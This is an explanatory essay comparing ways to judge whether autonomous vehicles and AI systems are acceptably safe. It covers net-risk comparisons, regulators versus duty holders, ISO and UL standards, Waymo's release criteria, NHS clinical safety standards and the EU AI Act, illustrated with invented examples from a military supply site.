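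A comparison also needs a reliable record of the old system. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, report that experts saw two problems with requiring autonomous systems to be as safe as today's systems: there was too little data about autonomous systems, and human drivers differ greatly by age, experience and country. The result can therefore depend on which drivers the vehicle is compared with. If average drivers have ten serious crashes in ten million miles and careful drivers have five, a vehicle that has seven over the same distance meets the standard set by average drivers but not the one set by careful drivers.

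### Safer on average, more dangerous for cyclists

Suppose self-driving vehicles replaced every car in a town and drove the same number of miles. The figures are invented:

| Serious injuries and deaths a year | Human drivers | Self-driving vehicles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 60 | 20 | −67% |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 15 | −40% |
| Motorcyclists | 10 | 5 | −50% |
| Cyclists | 5 | 10 | +100% |
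| Total | 100 | 50 | −50% |

The vehicles halve the total, so they easily pass GAMAB and have a strongly positive risk balance. They also double the danger to cyclists, who may never use them. This would count against them under the draft British principles, which require vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The railway's reference-system method would probably identify the problem too, since it compares hazards one by one and does not let a large gain on one offset a loss on another.

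Minimum endogenous mortality also protects individuals, but it can fail to distinguish between two risks that both exceed its limit. Suppose the town has 2,000 cyclists and one in ten of these casualties dies. Each cyclist's yearly chance of death rises from 1 in 4,000 with human drivers to 1 in 2,000 with autonomous vehicles. Both are far above the limit of 1 in 100,000, so human drivers would fail too, and the criterion would not show which was worse for cyclists.

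Someone also has to notice the increase. If human drivers injure five cyclists in an average year, chance alone will produce ten or more injuries about one year in thirty, so ten would be a fairly clear warning. In a trial a tenth of the size, the expected number would be half an injury a year at the human rate and one at double that rate. One year's count would then be almost no evidence about the risk to cyclists, even if the total looked encouraging. For small groups, a behavioural test, such as measuring how much room a vehicle leaves when it overtakes a bicycle, could provide evidence sooner.

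The example is hypothetical. The UK government cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, on 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. In that research, Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and at least 82% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The government notes that results might differ for other operators and on British roads.

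### Independence and knowledge

An outside regulator's staff do not have to meet the project's delivery date and are not promoted for keeping it on schedule. They can refuse permission without defying their own commander. The regulator also reviews many organisations' systems, so it may recognise a fault in one company's detector that it has already seen in another's.

A drawback of using an independent regulator is that it knows each system less well than the duty-holder does. Suppose a safety case makes 200 claims, one of them is badly wrong, and an inspector examines 20. If the inspector chooses at random, the chance of examining the wrong claim is 1 in 10. Choosing the claims that seem most important improves the odds only if the wrong claim is among them. With a learned system, the error might be in a routine statement that the training images represent the site.

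The railway assessor has a similar problem, because it relies on documents from the proposer to understand the change. ORR is in a weaker position still, because it must show a substantial risk before it can set aside the proposer's declaration. That works tolerably well for brakes, but with a learned detector ORR might have serious doubts that it cannot prove, because nobody knows the failure rate. The American defence standard handles this better by treating software as high-risk when the required safety work is missing.

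The duty holder's advantage in knowledge is limited, though, because a site commander depends on the supplier for nearly all information about the detector. A regulator could employ a few machine-learning specialists to work across hundreds of applications, while most sites could not hire even one. The best arrangement would probably combine the commander's knowledge of the site with the specialists' knowledge of the technology.

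### When approval replaces the operator's own judgement

Requiring a regulator's permission can also make an operator less careful. Suppose an operator's own review catches 80% of serious flaws, so 20% get through. A regulator that catches half of the remainder reduces this to 10%. But if the operator relaxes because the regulator will check anyway, and its own review now catches only 50%, then 25% get through, which is more than with no regulator. In this example, the regulator improves safety only if the operator's own review still catches more than 60% of serious flaws.

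The law is meant to prevent this by leaving those who create risks responsible for managing them. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, written for the nuclear industry, describes this rule as the key principle of British safety law. The rule does not guarantee that people will act on it. On the Nimrod, the project team was responsible for the safety case and still relied on other people's signatures.

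ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announces guidance meant to help licensees restore their safety cases "to their original purpose" as practical tools for managing risk. The wording implies that some safety cases had lost that purpose, perhaps because companies wrote them mainly to satisfy inspectors. Under the draft principles, the licensee is the prime user of its own safety case, and its directors, designers and operators should be able to understand it. A licensee that used AI could submit a fluent argument that nobody in the company had thought through. The principles require proper oversight when AI has helped to write a safety case, and disclosure when its influence is substantial.

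Strict liability gives drone owners a financial incentive to stay careful after approval, although insurance weakens it. A regulator can also ask the person who will run the system to explain its main hazards without notes. If the supply site needed outside permission, an inspector could ask the commander when the detector is most likely to miss someone and what the site does about it. The commander would not be ready to run the vehicles if their only answer was that the regulator had approved them.

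## Acceptance by compliance with standards

A written rule or standard sets the conditions for acceptance in advance, and the developer then shows that the system meets each one. This reduces the risk that two inspectors will reach different verdicts on the same safety case. What compliance proves depends on whether the rule or standard requires a level of performance, a way of working or a safety argument.

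| What the text fixes | Example for the supply vehicles | How a compliant vehicle could still kill someone |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Stop within eight metres from 20 kilometres an hour on dry ground | The detector never reports the person |
| Process | Analyse each hazard, derive requirements, test them and keep records | The analysis overlooked a hazard |
| Argument | Present a safety case, with evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe | The argument relies on a false claim |

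A tester could check a vehicle's stopping distance in an afternoon, while a reviewer might need weeks to assess its safety case. But a performance rule, such as a limit on stopping distance, works only if the people writing it already know which kinds of performance matter. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the Department for Transport on low-speed automated vehicles, advised against prescriptive approval because the technology was changing quickly and engineers had no standard way of assuring it. It recommended two safety cases, one from the manufacturer about the vehicle and one from the operator about the place of use. Tests in Greenwich and Coventry alone, for example, would not justify approval for a route in Milton Keynes.

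### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no government body approves the car before it goes on sale. Koopman and Widen describe the standards as specific tests of specific features, mostly of conventional vehicles, and call compliance "necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, can act later if a vehicle does not comply or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Compliance therefore does not protect a manufacturer from a recall. One recall concerned a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Another followed at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. The regulator acted on that pattern of crashes, not on a fault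 that engineers could reproduce.

This works best for vehicles that sell in large numbers, and only after people have been hurt. A million vehicles as dangerous as those in the supply fleet would kill about 100 people a year, and a pattern would soon emerge. The twenty vehicles on the site would kill about one person every 500 years, too few to reveal a pattern.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

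ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and society's moral standards determine what is unreasonable. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, which both cover automated driving, use the same idea with human driving as the baseline. The review notes, as a minor weakness, that the UN text does not tie this baseline to the system's operating envelope. This matters because a vehicle that drives only on motorways should be at least as safe as people are on motorways, where serious crashes are rarer per mile.

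Absence of unreasonable risk is a different test from ALARP. Once a risk counts as reasonable, the definition does not require the developer to consider whether a cheap precaution would reduce it further.

Three standards apply the idea to vehicles like these, and each covers something the others leave out or treat lightly.

**ISO 26262** deals with malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a software error. Engineers rate each hazard by severity, by how often people are exposed to it, and by how well someone could control the situation. The ratings determine how much mitigation the hazard needs. Controllability is an awkward measure for a driverless vehicle. If a brake valve sticks on an ordinary lorry, the driver can pull the handbrake, but a driverless supply vehicle has nobody to do so. Koopman and Widen also find an implicit assumption in the standard that a system is safe if it does exactly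 what its designers intended. But a detector may miss kneeling mechanics without having a broken part or an error in its code.

**ISO 21448** covers that kind of failure. It deals with incomplete requirements and the technical limits of sensors and software. A kneeling posture would be a "triggering condition", a circumstance that turns such a limit into dangerous behaviour. Engineers look for previously unknown dangerous scenarios and reduce the risk until they judge the remaining risk reasonable. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes acceptance criteria for particular scenarios and for the vehicle's overall risk, both of which developers should keep checking after deployment.

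The search may never find enough of the hazards. Koopman and Widen warn that an open environment can contain a very large number of them, each very rare. If the supply site could produce 10,000 such hazards, each arising once in 10 million vehicle-hours, the fleet would meet about 40 a year, nearly all for the first time. Fixing all of those would cut the following year's total by less than half a per cent. ISO 21448 allows for later improvement but presumes that the risk is already reasonable at first release.

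**UL 4600**, written for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case. Its definition of a safety case comes from Def Stan 00-56, so this American standard and British defence require much the same document. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, and includes long lists of prompts to help authors think of unusual conditions. It also allows considerable uncertainty to remain at first deployment, and requires developers to track safety indicators in service. But it gives the safety case's author enough latitude that two compliant companies could use very different thresholds.

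### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a self-driving vehicle is ready for the road. According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), the company decides by reviewing each new version of its driving system against twelve acceptance criteria, grouped here by subject.

| Subject | Criteria | What reviewers want to know |
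|---|---|---|
| Hazards and requirements | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Have engineers analysed faults and attacks, and does the system meet the resulting requirements? |
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; rules of the road | How does it compare with human driving, how often does it block traffic, and does it obey the law? |
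| Serious harm | Vulnerable road users; high-severity assessment | How does it behave near pedestrians and cyclists, and in situations that could badly injure someone? |
| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | Has somebody dealt with each reported fault, and can staff act quickly on a new one? |

Some criteria apply to the vehicle's performance and others to the engineering work behind it. For collision avoidance, engineers simulate conflicts that other road users start and compare the system with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. For system safety, they check whether the planned analyses are complete and how thorough they were.

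Waymo does not add the results into one number, because Favarò and colleagues consider a fully quantitative total unachievable at present. No criterion takes formal priority, and one poor result seldom decides the matter, although single events have blocked releases in the past. The decision goes through three levels:

1. **Methodology owners**, one for each method, propose targets and report the results.
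2. **A steering committee** of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation.
3. **The Safety Board** approves both the targets and the release, and is accountable for the decision.

The Board can also attach conditions. It can exclude driving in dense fog, introduce the release gradually, limit the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage among cities.

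This is close to duty-holder sign-off. A senior body considers the residual risk of one configuration in one operating envelope, and staff can suspend the service afterwards. The company sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which guards against choosing a threshold to fit the result. A separate team writes the safety case, so the testers are not the only people who judge the results.

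Unlike the Board, a duty holder is one named person and must show that the risk is ALARP. Favarò and colleagues do not explain what happens if the Board's members disagree. Everyone in Waymo's process, including the independent reviewers, works for a company that earns money from releases. Outsiders can see how Waymo decides but not how much risk it accepts, because the paper gives no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use.

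The mileage limit reduces the total number of injuries but does not make the cars safer per mile. Suppose a release causes one serious injury in 10 million miles. It would cause one every two years at 5 million miles a year, and ten a year at 100 million. The Board might accept the first and refuse the second, although a pedestrian who steps in front of one of the cars is in the same danger either way. A limit makes most sense while the injury rate per mile is uncertain, because it restricts the harm if the estimate is wrong.

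### Does net risk leave out too much?

Under a net-risk definition, a vehicle is safe enough if it causes less total harm than human drivers. Koopman and Widen think this definition leaves out much of what people mean by safety. They base their argument mainly on incidents with robotaxis and driver-assistance systems.

- **Risk transfer.** Total harm can fall while one group's risk rises. Of 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district.
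- **Negligent driving.** Rolling through stop signs might conceivably reduce rear-end collisions. A human driver who did it and hit somebody would still be negligent.
- **Harm without a crash.** Stationary robotaxis have obstructed emergency crews. One group of vehicles stopped in the street after a concert elsewhere in the city overloaded the phone network.
- **Changes in travel.** Robotaxis may attract passengers from public transport, which is much safer than driving.

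Invented figures can illustrate the last point. Suppose cars kill one person per 100 million passenger-miles, robotaxis 0.5 and buses 0.05. If 100 million robotaxi miles replace 60 million by car and 40 million by bus, expected deaths fall from 0.62 to 0.5. If they replace 40 million by car and 60 million by bus, expected deaths rise from 0.43 to 0.5, although robotaxis are still twice as safe as cars. Strictly, comparing robotaxis only with cars is a mistake in calculating net risk, since a wide enough count would include the bus passengers. The other three objections would still apply if net risk were calculated perfectly.

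Koopman and Widen would define safety by a set of constraints that come from the people affected, and a low net risk could be one of them. "Acceptable" would then mean that a safety case shows the system meets all the constraints. They would avoid using "safe" on its own but allow "acceptably safe". They would also drop the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, because an autonomous vehicle has to cope when it is outside its operating envelope.

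In reply to an earlier paper by Koopman and Widen, Favarò and colleagues call the choice between total harm and behaviour in single events a false one, and say that Waymo has long used both. The reply is partly convincing because their criteria cover blocked traffic, road law and vulnerable road users. But Waymo's reviewers weigh the criteria together, so a good result on collisions could in principle outweigh a poor one on blocked traffic, which a constraint in Koopman and Widen's sense does not allow.

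Constraints can conflict, as when a vehicle at a red light has a fire engine behind it and can make way only by crossing the line. They can also lead to more deaths, if a forbidden behaviour would have prevented more crashes than it caused. Somebody must choose the constraints, rank them and decide whose views count. It seems best to keep the list short, reserve it for harms that no safety gain elsewhere should excuse, such as doubling the danger to pedestrians, and leave the rest to judgement. Koopman and Widen offer their definitions as the start of a discussion.

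### The clinical safety officer in England

Health software in England must follow DCB0129, which applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160, which applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use them. As Flashman (2026) explains in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, the standards require a named clinical safety officer, who is a clinician with knowledge of risk management. They also require a hazard log, a clinical safety case and a documented decision about the residual risk, which the organisation accepts on its patients' behalf.

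Software that listens to consultations and writes the notes might record that a patient is not allergic to penicillin when she said that she was. The manufacturer's officer could log the hazard and rely on doctors to check every note. The hospital's officer would then have to consider whether doctors in a crowded emergency department have time to do so. HORIBA MIRA proposed a similar division for vehicles, since the manufacturer knows the product and the operator knows where it will be used.

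Central approval does not transfer responsibility for risk. In NHS Digital's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report*, the health service's clinical safety group endorses one programme's approach but leaves responsibility with the manufacturer and the organisation that deploys the software.

The 2018 versions of both standards are still in force. Health bodies must currently "have regard to" them, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards* overstates this duty by describing compliance as a legal requirement. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. NHS England consulted on revisions from 29 June to 11 September 2026 and plans to publish a response.

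Eleven focus groups in 2025 identified problems for the revision to address, including gaps on AI and insufficient means of enforcing compliance. They still wanted the standards to stay mandatory and found nothing that could replace them. Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, also supports the standards but thinks they have become paperwork for winning contracts. He wants officers to have more time, authority and protection. This is one person's view, but the focus groups' complaint about enforcement is consistent with it. The problem he describes also resembles one with duty holding, where a named person can sign but may not be free to refuse.

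### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a judgement about acceptable risk as part of compliance. Its *Article 9*, published online by the European Commission, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who decides this or what level of risk is acceptable, but the provider has to make the first judgement. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand.

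The article requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Read literally, this is stricter than ALARP. The £400,000 set of sensors for the supply fleet was feasible, and the site was excused from buying it only because of its cost. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the 2021 draft's approach unworkable and argued for adding reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations. The final article does not mention cost, but it calls for "an appropriate balance" between measures and covers only risks that design or technical information may reasonably reduce. The drawback of that limit is that a fault nobody can reasonably fix may fall outside the article altogether, much as a high risk can pass ALARP when no remedy exists.

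Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit checks, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system. VDE, a German technical association, confirms that no outside assessor takes part. Providers of biometric systems can use this route only if they have applied official European standards or specifications. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. A supplier might therefore retrain a detector within a documented plan without a new assessment, but the supply site's own rules would still require the duty holder's signature.

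None of this applies to the supply fleet as a military system, even if an EU country bought it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, a law firm's copy of the provision, excludes AI that is sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* explains that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that public international law is the better framework for defence. Because of the word "exclusively", the exemption would not cover sales of the same detector to civilian warehouses in the EU.

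The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules, the law firm Garrigues gives the date as 2 August 2028. Until then, providers can use Article 9 as a guide but do not have to comply with it.

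### Does compliance imply acceptable safety?

The claim that a compliant system is acceptably safe depends on three premises:

1. The standard covers every important hazard of this system in this place.
2. Meeting its conditions reduces the risk from those hazards to an acceptable level.
3. The system meets the conditions.

A certificate supports only the third. The first two are the completeness and validity that Bloomfield and colleagues demand of safety requirements. The committee that wrote the standard could not check them for a site it had never seen.

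The first premise fails when the committee did not foresee the hazard. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi behind an articulated bus. It tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into the bus. A test of following distance behind an ordinary car would not have revealed this fault. Other vehicles dragged fallen power lines down a street or got stuck in wet concrete. Process and argument standards are less vulnerable to unforeseen hazards because they require engineers to look for hazards and don't try to list them all. They still depend on how hard the engineers look, and Koopman and Widen warn that companies focused on compliance will interpret a definition in whichever way costs least.

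Defenders of standards reasonably reply that without a shared text, each signatory would invent their own test, and a strict commander might refuse the same vehicle that a lenient one accepted. Under a standard, both commanders ask the same questions, and a third person can check the answers. Standards also let one company learn from another's accident, because the next edition can take that accident into account.

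When everyone relies on the same standard, they can all miss the same hazard. Suppose ten depots each have a 40% chance of spotting an unusual hazard independently, while a standards committee has a 70% chance. Without the standard, four depots will be protected on average. With it, the average rises to seven, but there is a 30% chance that all ten miss the hazard. If the depots also keep looking for themselves and report what they find, the chance that at least one spots the hazard is over 99%, and all ten can then act. The standard is therefore most useful when people keep looking for hazards it may have missed.

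### Compliance in an ALARP argument

Compliance can support an ALARP argument as evidence of good practice, even if it does not prove that a system is acceptably safe. HORIBA MIRA reports that the standards for functional safety, for the limits of sensors and software, and for cybersecurity "capture industry best practice" and would let manufacturers argue their case through ALARP. HSE uses the term "good practice" more narrowly, only for practice that it recognises as satisfying the law. A site that cites a standard should therefore show both that the standard suits the hazard and that the vehicle complies.

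| Hazard on the supply site | Evidence of good practice | What the site must still show |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes overheat | Compliance with a recognised brake standard | The standard suits the vehicle's load and the site's slopes |
| The computer freezes | The ISO 26262 process | Engineers have allowed for the absence of a driver |
| The detector misses a kneeling mechanic | The ISO 21448 search for triggering conditions | The remaining misses are rare enough, and any further precaution would be grossly disproportionate |

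Compliance with standards may be nearly enough to show that the brakes are acceptably safe. It is weaker evidence for the detector, because it shows that the engineers searched in a recognised way but not that they have searched enough.

Suppose the four vehicles in the loading yard meet every relevant standard with a laser scanner at waist height. Together they cause 0.0012 deaths a year. A second scanner at knee height would halve that for 15 years and cost £30,000 in total. It would prevent 0.009 deaths, worth about £21,600 at the value used earlier. The site has to buy it, even though no standard mentions it, because its cost is 1.4 times its benefit and the factor for workers is 3.

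Compliance is even weaker evidence for someone who knows about a danger that the standard omits. In Mrs Baker's case, two companies understood the danger of noise better than most, so they lost the protection of the official limit earlier than the average employer did. A site commander whose technicians have reported that the detector misses kneeling mechanics would be in much the same position.
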